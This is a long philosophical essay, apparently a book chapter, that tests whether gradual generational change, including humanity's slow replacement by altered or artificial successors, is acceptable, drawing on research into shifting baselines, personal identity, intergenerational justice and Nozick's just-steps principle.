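Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries that compared how older and younger people perceive their natural surroundings. Of the 77 measures in these studies, 64 showed a clear direction, and older people had the higher baseline in 55 of those. Some differences were large. In Italy, the youngest fishers thought that over 80 percent fewer sea-floor species had declined than the oldest did.

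The review makes it likely that the effect is common, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is, because it counts the direction of each result, not its size. Researchers who found no difference between age groups may not have published, and older people may remember the past as richer than it was, although nearly all the studies came from places where nature was deteriorating. Every study compared age groups at a single time instead of following the same people. About four-fifths of the measures came from people such as farmers and fishers, whose work depends on noticing the weather and the catch.

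Baselines can also move quickly within one lifetime. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion tweets posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted tweets about the weather and compared the temperature with the local 1981–1990 average for that time of year. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

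When cold weather was colder than usual, people talked about it. But in counties that had been unusually cold for more than five years in a row, people no longer remarked on it. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier. Humid heat lost its novelty even faster, though those estimates are less precise.

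Moore and colleagues then asked whether people had stopped commenting because the weather no longer bothered them. They measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made those tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. They conclude that people had come to see the conditions as normal without adapting to them.

This is the most useful result for premise 2, because the fall in complaints did not mean people were coping. The evidence is indirect, since people who tweet don't represent the whole country and people can tweet less about the cold without accepting it. The data also cover at most fifteen years of weather, and a succession might take a thousand.

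The study also applied its moving baseline to climate projections for a high-emissions future. In these projections, the United States becomes much hotter over this century than it was in 1981–2010, but the average year is only slightly warmer than people will have come to expect, and about a quarter of years feel cooler than expected.

### Trends that are hard to see

Memory is only part of the difficulty, because people can underrate a slow trend even when they can see all of it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people climate records for a town. Some participants saw temperatures and others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each winter, according to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, a post about the study. The researchers matched the strength of the two trends and asked everyone how much climate change had affected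 the town.

Those who saw the lake record thought the town had suffered more, and even that its temperature had changed more, though they hadn't seen any temperatures. The result held with real lakes and real temperatures. The difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The preprint of *Binary climate data visuals* reports 799 participants across the experiments. Liu and colleagues suspect that a yes-or-no record creates an illusion of a sudden break.

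A society in the middle of a succession could record the change in two ways. It could publish the average share of artificial tissue in the population, which would rise by a percentage point or two every few decades. Or it could publish whether any child was born that year without a machine, and one year the answer would be no. People would probably find the second record more alarming, even if both described the same trend. Their alarm at the second record and their calm at the first would both be poor guides to how bad the change was.

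### Whether small steps weaken resistance

If people notice slow change less, they may also object to it less. The best-known experiment on this is no longer reliable evidence, although it seems to fit the argument from small steps closely. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 people, mostly students, to look at pictures of a jar of pennies and approve or reject estimates of how much money it held. The jar always held about $10. To approve an estimate, participants signed a statement that it was accurate to within 10 percent. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved, but risked a $5 fine if a random check found the estimate too far off.

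Half the participants saw honest estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round to the same $14. In the last six rounds, when both groups judged identical estimates, those who had seen the gradual rise approved 52 percent of them and those who had seen the jump approved 24 percent. In a second experiment with 74 people, the approval rates over two rounds were 43 percent and 12 percent, respectively.

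Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication that did not confirm the findings, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. The failed replication alone would be reason enough to set the paper's numbers aside. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators account for the data in their joint papers. According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's experiments, and Bazerman never had the raw data. Gino was accused of unethical behavior in 2021 and lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025, according to GBH's *Harvard professor sees academic scandal as a wake up call* (2025).

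Related experiments have produced conflicting results. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) reports that people behave less ethically when their indiscretions increase gradually. But *The road to bribery and corruption* (Köbis, Van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they faced the option directly than when they approached it gradually. Both studies concern people's own misconduct, whereas Gino and Bazerman tested what people tolerate in others, and a succession would involve both. The idea that small steps wear down moral resistance is plausible, but the experimental support for it is much weaker than the support for shifting baselines.

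Sometimes people's standards become stricter as conditions change. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people a thousand dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the share of blue dots fell from half to 6 percent for some participants, they began to call purple dots blue. The same thing happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. Warning people about the effect did not prevent it, and neither did paying them to resist it.

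Sorting dots on a screen is very different from raising children, but the result suggests how each step in humanity's replacement could seem to solve a problem. Suppose that early gene edits remove most serious disease. The next generations, who rarely see serious illness, may come to regard a bad back or a poor memory as one and want to edit those out too. By the twentieth generation, an ordinary human body might seem to need urgent treatment. Each generation would sincerely believe it was relieving suffering, though the first would have called many of the later treatments unnecessary.

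### Misjudging one's future self

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) gives some reason to doubt people who say, at the start of a long change, that they know what they value and would stop before it went too far. In its studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, some reported how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than slightly younger people predicted. In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favorite band from ten years ago perform now.

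Part of the gap could come from people exaggerating how much they have changed. For personality, however, the change people remembered was close to the change measured by a survey that tested the same adults twice, about a decade apart. This comparison covers only about a decade of each person's life, and people may predict their descendants' values better or worse than their own.

If the illusion does extend that far, it is a problem for both sides. Members of the third generation who accept an implant because they are sure that somebody will call a halt later are probably overestimating how much later people will resemble them. Opponents who say that nobody could ever be content in such a world are probably making the same mistake. But the fact that people would come to accept something they now reject doesn't show that they are wrong to reject it now.

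None of these researchers asked anyone about the replacement of humanity. A direct test would be to describe the same world without humans to two groups, telling one that the change took a year, the other that it took a thousand, and both that nobody died early. If the second group was more lenient, that would show that slowness in itself affects people's judgement, but not which group had judged correctly.

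The same habits of mind also keep people from noticing good changes. For most of history, a large share of children died before they grew up, and today most parents in rich countries hardly think about the fact that theirs will probably live. Their baseline has shifted as much as any fisherman's, yet the fall in child mortality is one of the best changes in history. So a generation's failure to notice a change is not evidence that the change was harmful. People's ease with the result is evidence that the change was good only if they have learned to live well, which we can find out only by looking at how their lives go.

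## Care that passes from one generation to the next

The third premise of the argument from small steps requires that care link each stage to the next. Without this requirement, forty generations could each live well and still have nothing to do with one another. Parents bring up their successors and the successors remember their parents, which makes the whole process look like inheritance rather than conquest. Philosophers have studied such links most closely within a single life, because many small steps also separate an old man from the boy he used to be.

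### Connectedness, continuity and Methuselah

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), distinguished two ways a person now can be related to a person later. Connectedness consists of direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still holding a belief or desire. Continuity is an overlapping chain of such links, with enough of them holding from each day to the next. Parfit set the threshold at half the number that hold over any day in the life of nearly every actual person.

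A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing about being six and want none of the things she wanted then. She is barely connected to that child, but she is continuous with her, because each day of her life was strongly connected to the day before. Connectedness comes in degrees, and strong connections between each day and the next don't guarantee a strong connection between the first day and the last. Continuity holds across the whole series, so it can join two people who have nothing in common.

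The philosopher David Lewis took this to an extreme in *Survival and Identity* (1976) with the biblical Methuselah, who lives to 969. Lewis gives him an ordinary mind, in which new memories crowd out the old. At 150 he remembers hardly anything from before he was 20, and at 200 hardly anything from before he was 70. His character and opinions at 90 have almost vanished by 220. He learns not to set goals too far ahead, because he will stop caring about them. He changes little from one day to the next, but by his death he shares almost nothing with the man he was at 100.

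Lewis thought that stages of a life belong to the same person only if they are connected, and he suggested 137 years as an arbitrary cut-off for Methuselah. On this view, a body that lives for centuries contains many overlapping persons. According to *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001), supporters of the standard psychological theory of identity disagree. They hold that a future person can be you, and can have what matters in your survival, without any direct link to you now.

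### Which link makes concern reasonable

Until recently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, philosophers generally assumed that we have special reason to care about our own future because it is ours. Some thought this concern would have no basis if identity were only a series of psychological links. Richard Swinburne said that such continuity has no value in itself, so we should be indifferent to whether we live or die. Parfit (1982) replied that this goes too far. He thought that we have reason to care about the links themselves, and that connectedness matters more than continuity.

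Parfit's case is much stronger for the modest claim that caring less about a distant and weakly connected later self can be reasonable. The stricter claim, that we should care about our later selves only in proportion to how closely they resemble us, has odd results. An alcoholic who hopes to be sober in ten years hopes to lose some of her strongest desires, and it would be absurd to tell her to care less about her sober self for that reason. She cares about which links survive, so she would gladly lose the craving but would be horrified to lose her love for her children.

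We also care about the future in more than one way. Suppose Methuselah, at 100, learns that he will have an agonising illness at 900. He may well dread it. Bernard Williams argued in 1970 that we would fear torture even if someone promised to wipe our memories first, so dread does not seem to need much connectedness. Now suppose Methuselah has also just begun an epic poem that he expects to take eight centuries. Continuity gives him no reason to think anyone will finish it, because the old man, though linked to him by an unbroken chain of days, will have no interest in the poem. So continuity may be enough for someone to want a later self to be well, but only connectedness keeps their projects going.

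The same distinction applies to generations. A woman who knew her grandparents and lives to know her grandchildren has direct links to five generations, including her own. Over forty generations, nearly all pairs of generations are linked only by a chain of such overlaps. A defender of gradual succession can therefore promise a good deal of continuity, which is all the argument's third premise requires.

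Parfit's theory even seems to help those who defend replacement by machines. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer 2020) explains that Parfit thought the links matter whatever causes them. A change from flesh to silicon would therefore not by itself break a chain, and Moravec's patient could wake up in a new body with everything that matters intact. But this supports replacement only as long as the important links hold.

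### The chain of love

Environmental philosophers have long wondered what could move anyone to make sacrifices for people centuries away. John Passmore's answer is known as the chain of love, which *The Motivation Problem, Future Generations* (2019) sets out and tries to improve. Passmore accepts that nobody loves their grandchildren's grandchildren: "They cannot love what they do not know." But people who love their grandchildren hope that those grandchildren will have grandchildren to love too, and to that extent they care about people they will never meet. Each generation looks after its children and grandchildren, who do the same in turn, and nobody has to guess what people will need in a thousand years. Each generation is also better placed than any earlier one to know what its own children need.

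The philosopher Ernest Partridge raised two objections to this. The chain seems to excuse people without children, and a parent's love usually weakens with each generation and hardly counts after a few. *The Motivation Problem, Future Generations* answers both by replacing love with a rule that each generation should leave the earth no worse than it found it. Childless people can follow this rule, and nobody has to feel anything for distant descendants, because it concerns only the next generation.

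The rule protects rivers well, because people a thousand years apart would mostly agree about what makes a river dirty. It protects much less when people's standards change along with their surroundings. If the twentieth generation has no use for churches or orchestras, it can hand on a world without them and sincerely say it is no worse.

### The chain of obligation

A duty would be more reliable than love, since it also binds people who feel no love. In *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation* (1992), the economist Richard Howarth showed how duties to living children can add up to a duty that extends indefinitely into the future. He imagines a society where adults live on corn and infants on their mothers' milk. The adults plant whatever corn they don't eat, and the infants use the crop when they grow up.

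Howarth assumes that people alive at the same time, including infants, should have equal shares over their lives. He also assumes that it is wrong to put others in a position where they can't fulfil their moral duties, or to create people whose lives are not worth living.

Suppose the adults begin with 100 sacks of corn, planted corn doubles by the next generation, and each generation needs to eat 20 sacks for its lives to be worth living. If the adults want to treat their own infants as equals and only make life worth living for everyone after that, they can eat 60 sacks and plant 40. Their children harvest 80, eat 60 and plant 20. The grandchildren harvest 40, and from then on every generation eats 20 and plants 20.

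Everyone seems to have been treated properly until the children grow up and have infants of their own. Those infants are now actual people, no longer merely possible, and they have the same claim to an equal share that their parents had. The children can eat as well as their parents did only if their own infants get a third as much. The children's parents have therefore wronged them by leaving them unable to have a fair share and still do right by their infants.

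If each generation ate 51 sacks, the first five could manage it, but the sixth would inherit only 38. The fifth generation can't in good conscience let that happen, so it must eat less, which means the fourth should have left it more, and so on back to the first. The most that every generation can eat, forever, is 50 sacks.

The chain avoids the non-identity problem because each generation owes its duty to children who already exist. It also avoids Partridge's worry about the childless, since those children are everybody's contemporaries. Anca Gheaus (2017), in *The chain of love and duty*, makes a similar argument from the rights of children. She argues that because raising children is central to most people's idea of a good life, adults owe today's children the chance to raise children themselves, in conditions that let their own children do the same. Gheaus says this creates a duty to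 leave enough for indefinitely many generations.

These arguments are strong, and they would condemn many ways of replacing humanity. A generation that used up the planet to build its successors' rivals would break Howarth's chain at once, and one that left its children unable to raise any of their own would violate Gheaus's duty. But Howarth assumes that people born at different times are psychologically alike, which would not be true in a gradual succession. He says that corn stands for everything that makes life good, including listening to Mozart and walking in quiet woods, and that we must leave our successors a world as satisfying to them as ours was to us. What satisfies them depends on what they are like. If the tenth generation's children run on electricity and find Mozart dull, their parents can meet the obligation by leaving them solar panels. Every generation would then get its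 fair share, even though the woods and the music would be gone.

Gheaus's version has the same weakness if a step changes people's wish to be parents, which supports the duty. Suppose the thirtieth generation designs children who have no desire to be parents. Those children lose nothing they want, so whether they have been wronged depends on whether being a parent is good for people who don't care about it.

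### Not knowing what to want for them

In 1972, the legal philosopher Martin Golding described future people as a community "with which we cannot expect to share a common life". He argued that we have obligations to them only if they belong to our moral community, which depends on whether our idea of a good life applies to them. The more remote they are, the less we can say about whether it does, so we probably don't know what to want for them.

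Someone in the first generation who wanted to leave something useful to the fortieth would struggle to know what to choose. Clean water and good farmland are useless to people who don't drink or eat, a library to people who don't enjoy reading, and a hospital to people whose bodies don't fall ill. The donor might fall back on leaving a supply of energy and promising not to leave poison behind. Norman Care, another sceptic, thought that because we don't know what future people will hope for or fear, their interests can't move us as those of particular people do.

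*Justice and Future Generations* objects that Golding's view leads to an odd kind of relativism. If our duties end where shared ideals end, we would owe people less merely because they had come to disagree with us. Yet we surely have a duty not to torture people forty generations from now, because pain is bad for them whatever their ideals.

The political theorist Avner de-Shalit (1995), in *Why Posterity Matters*, allows for this by separating duties to provide from duties not to harm. He thinks our duties to provide come from belonging to a community that extends over generations. As evidence that such communities exist, he points to customs such as baptising children, opening parliaments with old ceremonies and honouring soldiers who died before we were born. Duties to provide "fade away" in the very remote future. On his view, we owe the people of 3993 no share of our coal, but we still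 must not leave them leaking nuclear waste. De-Shalit says our concern for them resembles what many Westerners feel about starving people in a distant country with whom they share no communal life.

De-Shalit also insists that members of a community must be free to examine its values, change them or leave. This condition is attractive, because a community that denied its members these freedoms would be a kind of prison. But it means that membership can't guarantee that any particular value will survive. Descendants may legitimately change the values so much that their ancestors would no longer recognise the community.

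De-Shalit's argument that our duties fade with distance is about what we owe to future people. It doesn't show that we needn't worry about what the fortieth generation is like, as a defender of succession might hope. Someone can regret that music will die out without thinking that its disappearance wrongs anyone alive at the time. *The Community, the Nation, and Obligations to Future Generations* argues that people whose sense of self includes a nation stretching into the future are harmed now when others ruin that future.

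### Wanting heirs to what we value

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked how we would feel if we learned that humanity was about to end without anyone dying early, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where no more babies are born. He thought that many of our activities would come to seem pointless, including some that benefit us in our own lifetimes. One reason is that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. A person who loves a language wants people to go on speaking it, which will happen only if there are future people and some of them care about it.

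*Environmental Ethics*, from Ernest Partridge's website, contains a similar case, in which people learn that all human life and culture will end in two hundred years. Most people would find the thought dreadful. The chain of love can't easily explain this reaction, because everyone they love, including their grandchildren, will be dead by then. Scheffler's explanation fits it well, since the things they value would be lost whenever the end came.

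Nobody has tested what people would do. The philosopher Agnes Callard and Robin Hanson discuss the case in *Future Generations*, an episode of their podcast *Minds Almost Meeting*. Callard expects panic and a collapse of cooperation. Hanson expects people to be sad and perhaps to take their last years more seriously, like colonists on Mars who have watched an asteroid destroy the Earth. Both are guessing from intuition. But Scheffler's point about valuing doesn't depend on anyone's despair, because people can badly want something to last and still carry on with their lives if it won't.

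Hanson adds a case that separates two things we usually want together, descendants and successors who love what we love. An islander sees lava coming down the hill toward everyone he knows. He remembers that people from another island once visited, and he takes some comfort in knowing that somebody will go on. Suppose those strangers also sing and tell stories. The first of our forty generations might then face a hard choice between leaving the world to strangers who love what it loves and leaving it to its own descendants, whom an unbroken line of parents has brought up to love none of it. Someone who hesitates cares whether the things they love continue, as well as whether their line does.

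Scheffler's view doesn't require that our successors share our tastes. Hanson notes that people might be content if their descendants still liked some kind of music, or still met for meals, even with unfamiliar food. If we care only about features that general, a great deal of change is harmless. But people disagree about how much change is acceptable, and many readers of Hanson's book about a future of brain emulations told him they would rather everything ended than have such beings for descendants.

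### Forty loving parents

In a hypothetical family, the first woman loves her daughter, her church, the violin and the river she grew up beside. The daughter adores her mother, gives up the church and plays the violin on her mother's birthday. Her son remembers those birthdays fondly and keeps the violin in a cupboard. His daughter has never lived near a river and doesn't see the appeal. The pattern continues as later generations get implants and then artificial bodies. Every parent loves their child, sits up with it when it is frightened and leaves it everything it needs, and the child mourns the parent and can describe the parent's voice years later. The fortieth member of the family remembers its parent perfectly, but it has no interest in music, God, rivers or having children, and it would not care about the first woman's daughter if it met her.

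No step in the chain involves abandonment, which would be terrible. Nobody pushed the old aside or left the young to fend for themselves, and everyone had company when they died. A defender of gradual replacement can fairly say that this family's history is much better than a succession in which a company switched on a new population of minds and lost interest in the old one.

Yet nothing the woman loved has arrived, and this can happen even if every parent does a good job. Love between parents and children is supposed to survive disagreement. Callard once told her five-year-old son that she had trouble respecting acting as a career, and he asked whether she would stop loving him if he became an actor. Any good parent would say no. A mother whose affection depended on her daughter's playing the violin would be a worse mother, though she might do more to keep violin playing alive. The chain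 is strong because parents' love doesn't depend on what their children value, and for the same reason almost anything can drop out of it.

Better memory wouldn't help much. Lewis's Methuselah loses his memories and his ambitions together, but a machine could keep one without the other. The fortieth member might remember every note of every birthday concert and have no wish to hear any of them.

The defender's one remaining good reply is that each of the first thirty-nine members loved a child, as the woman did. If the family carried on, parental love would be passed down forever, and that was probably what she valued most. Passmore similarly hoped that our grandchildren will have grandchildren to love. If that hope came true, the chain would preserve something precious.

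It would also raise Callard's worry about living for future generations at all. Her parents and grandparents, some of them Holocaust survivors, saw every decision as being for their children. She asks whether anyone ever benefits if those children must live for their own children in turn, and calls this a pyramid scheme. The woman wanted her daughter to have a good life, which in her mind included music and the river, and not just someone else to love. If music and the river go and nothing worthwhile replaces them, later parents will have less to wish for their children beyond having children of their own.

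## Whether approval carries along a chain of generations

Every parent in that family could truthfully say that their child had turned out well. The first woman was sorry about the church, but she approved of her daughter, who approved of her son, and so on down the line. A defender of the argument from small steps will want to conclude from these approvals that the family approved of where it ended up. That conclusion requires the transmission principle, which is awkward to apply to approval.

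### Stepwise and endpoint endorsement

Let E(i, j) mean that generation i approves of generation j as its successor. A series of generations from 0 to n has stepwise endorsement if each generation approves of the next, that is, if E(i, i+1) holds for every i from 0 to n − 1. It has endpoint endorsement if the first generation approves of the last, that is, if E(0, n) holds.

Approval isn't transitive, at least when people approve of successors whose values are close enough to their own. E(i, j) and E(j, k) can both hold while E(i, k) fails, because small differences in values can add up to a large one. Forty stepwise approvals therefore don't guarantee that the first generation would approve of the last.

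Approval would carry along the whole chain if each person approved of their child and, in advance, of anyone that child approved of on the same terms. The first woman would then be committed to approving of her grandson, his daughter, and eventually the fortieth member of the family. People do trust each other like this for a generation or two, for instance when they leave money to a daughter to pass on as she thinks best. Over forty generations, though, the woman would have to rely on people whose judgement might appal her, and her approval would resemble the blanket consent that makes bioethicists wary.

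### Values as directions

A simple model gives an idea of how quickly the two kinds of endorsement can diverge. It represents each generation's values as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each thing people might care about, such as music, religion or family. The arrow's direction represents the generation's priorities. The cosine of the angle between two generations' arrows measures their agreement. It is 1 when their priorities are the same and the arrows point the same way, 0 when their priorities are unrelated and the arrows are at right angles, and −1 when their priorities are opposite and the arrows point in opposite directions.

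Suppose each generation approves of successors whose values lie within 10 degrees of its own, and each new generation differs from the last by the full 10 degrees. The cosine of 10 degrees is 0.985, so adjacent generations agree almost perfectly.

If every step turns the same way, the angles simply add up. After nine steps the first and tenth generations are at right angles, and their agreement is zero. After eighteen steps the values are the exact opposite of what they were. At no point did anyone see a child whose agreement with them fell below 0.985. (After thirty-six steps the arrow would be back where it started, which is a quirk of using directions and no reason to expect our descendants to come round.)

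If the steps go in random directions, agreement with generation 0 falls more slowly. Each new arrow is the old one multiplied by cos 10°, plus a sideways push of size sin 10°. A random push is as likely to lean toward the original values as away from them, so on average only the multiplication changes the agreement. The expected agreement after n steps is therefore 0.985 to the power n, which is about 0.54 after 40 steps, 0.47 after 50 and 0.22 after 100.

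Endpoint endorsement fails long before that. In a space with many dimensions, two random 10-degree steps usually leave values about 14 degrees from where they began, so the first generation would disapprove of its grandchildren. Real grandparents are more tolerant. If the first generation accepted a difference of up to 30 degrees and the steps stayed at 10, it would on average approve of everyone up to the ninth step of a random path, but only up to the third step of a straight one.

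The 10 degrees are arbitrary, and people don't weigh all their values equally. A father may not mind his son giving up the violin but be horrified if the son enjoys hurting animals. Parents also approve of their children for reasons that have little to do with likeness.

The model's biggest omission is that it doesn't separate change for good reasons from value drift, which is change that does not come from good reasons. Suppose the first generation thinks that some people are natural slaves, and the tenth thinks this is monstrous. The angle between them in the model is large, and it would be just as large if the change had gone the other way. But the first generation might have changed its mind too if it had heard the arguments that persuaded the later ones. A student who would laugh at a surprising theorem can come to accept it by following the proof line by line, and moral progress may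 sometimes work like that. A record of who approved of whom doesn't separate the two kinds of change either. So the arithmetic shows that the last generation may be one that the first would reject, but not which of them would be right.

### Why ownership might be different

The best argument that approval carries along a chain of generations comes from the theory of property. Nozick writes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." The steps he means are just acquisition and just transfer, which he holds are the only ways to become entitled to anything.

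Suppose someone built a house on unclaimed land, and it has since passed through forty owners by sale, gift or inheritance. We can check whether the present owner is entitled to it by going through the deeds. If every transfer was in order, nothing else needs checking, because on Nozick's view a just distribution doesn't have to match any ideal pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* calls this a historical doctrine, as opposed to "end-state" and "patterned" ones. Each transfer also passes on the same right, so the fortieth owner gets exactly what the thirty-ninth had. It is therefore quite plausible that ownership remains just through any number of transfers.

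Nozick compares just transfers to valid rules of logic, which preserve truth from premises to conclusion however long the proof. But he adds that the just transfers must actually have happened. A conclusion that could be deduced from true premises is true even if nobody has deduced it, but a thief is not entitled to what he stole just because his victims could have given it to him.

That restriction matters for succession because a defender may cite the forty-generation story as reassurance about a different route. If machines displaced humanity through fraud, the displacement would not be excused just because loving parents could have produced the same world in a thousand years.

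Approval also differs from a title deed because the thirty-ninth generation makes a new judgement, by its own standards, about a new set of people, rather than passing on the first generation's approval. A closer comparison would be a deed in which every heir may change one word. Each change might be sensible, and the fortieth heir might still inherit something quite different from the original property. An owner can also pass on only what they own, and it is hard to see who owns the future of humanity.

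### Cohen's reply

Even for property, the principle is open to dispute. Cohen, in *Justice, freedom, and market transactions* (1995), complains that Nozick is so sure of the formula that he applies it without arguing for it. Cohen separates the justice of a transaction from the justice of its result, and the example of basketball fans making Wilt Chamberlain rich shows why the two might differ.

In Nozick's example, each fan pays 25 cents to see Chamberlain play. Nozick assumes that anyone willing to do this is willing for Chamberlain to have the money. But as *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005) explains Cohen's argument, the fans may care about living in an equal society and prefer giving up basketball to creating a new class of very rich people. Each of them might skip the game if enough others did, but nobody wants to stay at home alone while the inequality arises anyway. So they all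 freely buy tickets and end up with a society that most of them would have voted against. Cohen suggests a tax that limits differences in wealth, so that people could enjoy the game without worrying about the combined effect of their payments.

Some fans may care more about basketball than equality. Even then, Cohen says, other people have a stake in the sale. Nozick thinks the sale leaves them unaffected because they still have everything they had before. But what a person can do with their share depends on what others have. Someone with an average income can buy a home in a town of average incomes, but perhaps not after a hundred millionaires move in. Cohen says the unborn may also have an interest against the sale.

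A defender of Nozick can try to answer these worries by building limits into the rights themselves. *G.A. Cohen, Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1998), a critical notice of the book that contains Cohen's chapter, argues roughly this and concludes that the objection to the just-steps principle fails. Nozick had already accepted one such limit. He agrees that nobody may buy up all the drinkable water in the world, and that the owner of the only water hole left in a desert after the others dry up may not charge whatever he likes. If the right to buy water includes that limit, a purchase that breaks it was never a just step, so it is not a counterexample to the principle.

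The rescue makes it harder to judge a single purchase, because the one that corners the market can look exactly like the first, with a willing buyer, a willing seller and a fair price. To know that it is unjust, we have to know how much water the buyer already has. Someone could defend the transmission principle for succession in the same way, by counting a step as acceptable only if it doesn't help to produce an unacceptable world. That would save the principle, but consent, adaptation and care could no longer make a step acceptable by themselves, and we would have to judge the world the steps lead to before we could approve the first implant.

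### The Tale of the Slave

Nozick's own book contains a story in nine cases that is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on stepwise endorsement. He asks the reader to imagine being the slave in it.

At the start, a brutal master beats his slave whenever he feels like it. In the second case he is kinder and beats the slave only for breaking stated rules. Then he has a group of slaves and divides things among them by need and merit. Next he requires only three days' work a week, and after that he lets his slaves take jobs in the city if they send him three-sevenths of their wages. He can still change the fraction, call them back in an emergency, and forbid risky pastimes such as mountain climbing.

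In the sixth case of Nozick's tale, the master hands over his power to his 10,000 other slaves, who vote on how much of everyone's earnings to take and what to forbid. The slave has no vote, and so has 10,000 masters instead of one. In the seventh, the slave may join their discussions. In the eighth, they agree to count the slave's vote if they split 5,000 to 5,000, which has never happened. In the ninth and last, they count the slave's vote with their own, but it still affects the result only if the others tie. Nozick then asks which transition made it no longer the tale of a slave.

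He meant this as an attack on the modern democratic state, which looks much like the ninth case. One reply is that the slave doesn't get the right to leave for good in any of the nine cases, while citizens of most democracies have that right. If it were added, one might reasonably say that the slavery had ended.

The story is relevant to succession whether or not that reply works. The slave would welcome nearly every change, because nearly every one is an improvement, yet may still end up under an arrangement that nobody would choose from scratch. This doesn't refute Nozick's just-steps principle, because the story begins with an injustice. But anyone who argues that a result is acceptable because each step was approved has to explain why the slave's approval doesn't make the final arrangement acceptable.

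A defender of succession may answer with Nozick's question and ask which of the forty steps ended humanity. Nozick also explains why such challenges seldom convince anyone. Someone who is sure about the last case can admit that the line is hard to draw and still insist that it falls somewhere before that case. An opponent of succession can give the same answer without naming the generation in which humanity ended. A defender who is equally sure that the final world is fine can hold to that judgment too, so the series by itself won't change either one's mind.

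In another of Nozick's stories, people exchange shares in themselves, through steps "each arguably unobjectionable", until everybody owns an equal part of everybody else. Some of their children grow up and refuse to sign. Some directors of the resulting corporation argue that the children agreed by staying, and one argues that whoever owns the parents owns the children too, because parents own their children. In the end the children may refuse to join if they leave, but that would mean going to Mars, where no settlement has lasted more than six months.

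### Silkworms, butterflies and people

In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume argues that if one generation died all at once and another took its place, "as is the case with silk-worms and butterflies", the newcomers could choose their own government by general consent and ignore their ancestors' laws. But humans die and are born one at a time, so each newcomer enters a society that already has rules, and stability requires most newcomers to follow them.

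The notation E(10, 11) wrongly implies that the tenth generation judges the eleventh at a single moment. At any given time, some members of the tenth generation are infants and others are already grandparents, and many already have the changes that the others are supposed to be deciding about. The overlap between generations lets them care for one another, but it also prevents any generation from making a single, separate choice about the next.

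Hume argued against the theory that governments get their authority from an agreement among the first citizens. For an ancient agreement to matter now, he objects, the consent of the fathers would have to bind their children down to the most remote generations, which the theory's own republican supporters would never accept. He also rejects the reply that people consent by staying, because a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day can't really leave. We might as well say that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep, and would drown if he jumped off, agrees to obey the captain by remaining on board.

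He also thinks that authority often comes before consent and produces it. People obey a conqueror out of fear, but their descendants get used to his family's rule and consent willingly, because they think long possession has given the family a right to it. If the twentieth generation approves of artificial bodies mainly because such bodies have existed for three hundred years, its approval can't be what made them acceptable.

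Hume calls consent the best and most sacred foundation a government can have, but says such consent has hardly ever existed. In the revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred people decided who would be king for nearly ten million. Most of the ten million went along with the decision, but Hume asks whether they were given any choice. In a slow succession, much of what looks like approval by each generation would probably also be people going along with a decision others had made.

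### Nineteen years

Jefferson drew a more radical conclusion from the way generations replace one another. In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* of September 1789, he argues that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning they may use it and enjoy what it produces but do not own it outright, and that the dead have no rights over it. He says that by the law of nature, one generation is to another as one independent nation is to another.

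Jefferson begins with a population much like Hume's silkworms, in which everyone is born on the same day, comes of age at 21 and dies 34 years later. This generation can take on debts for 34 years when it is 21, but for only one year when it is 54, because after that somebody else would have to pay. Real populations change daily, so he turns to a table of deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. A society with 23,994 births a year would always have 348,417 people over 21, half of whom would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounds this up to 19 years and concludes that no debt, law or constitution is valid for longer, and that enforcing one after that is "an act of force and not of right".

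He thinks it isn't enough that later people could repeal a law they dislike. Factions capture assemblies, bribery corrupts them, and representation is unequal, so a bad law can survive even if most people oppose it. A law that expires needs fresh support to continue, so it can't survive through inertia alone.

Jefferson's rule is about the most serious form of stepwise endorsement. Over a thousand years, it would require people to renew their approval more than fifty times. It also gives the best reason for ignoring endpoint endorsement. If the dead have no authority over the living, generation 0 has no right to veto generation 40.

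But Jefferson's standard counts against many of the steps themselves. It lets a generation alter itself as much as it likes, provided that its successors can refuse to continue. A law can lapse after 19 years and a debt can be voided, but if the fifth generation loses the ability to have children without machines, that loss doesn't lapse, and the sixth generation is bound by it. A succession in which every generation could refuse to continue would be very unusual.

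Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, admires Jefferson's idea but doubts that it would work. A government that people must re-create every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, breed factions and risk a gap with no government at all. Property would fall in value as each deadline approached, since nobody could be sure of keeping it. He also argues that the living owe something for the improvements the dead made, since nature gave them the earth only in its natural state. If a country borrows to repel an invasion whose effects would have lasted for generations, it is fair for later people to help pay. The living may pass on burdens as long as these don't exceed the benefits that come with them.

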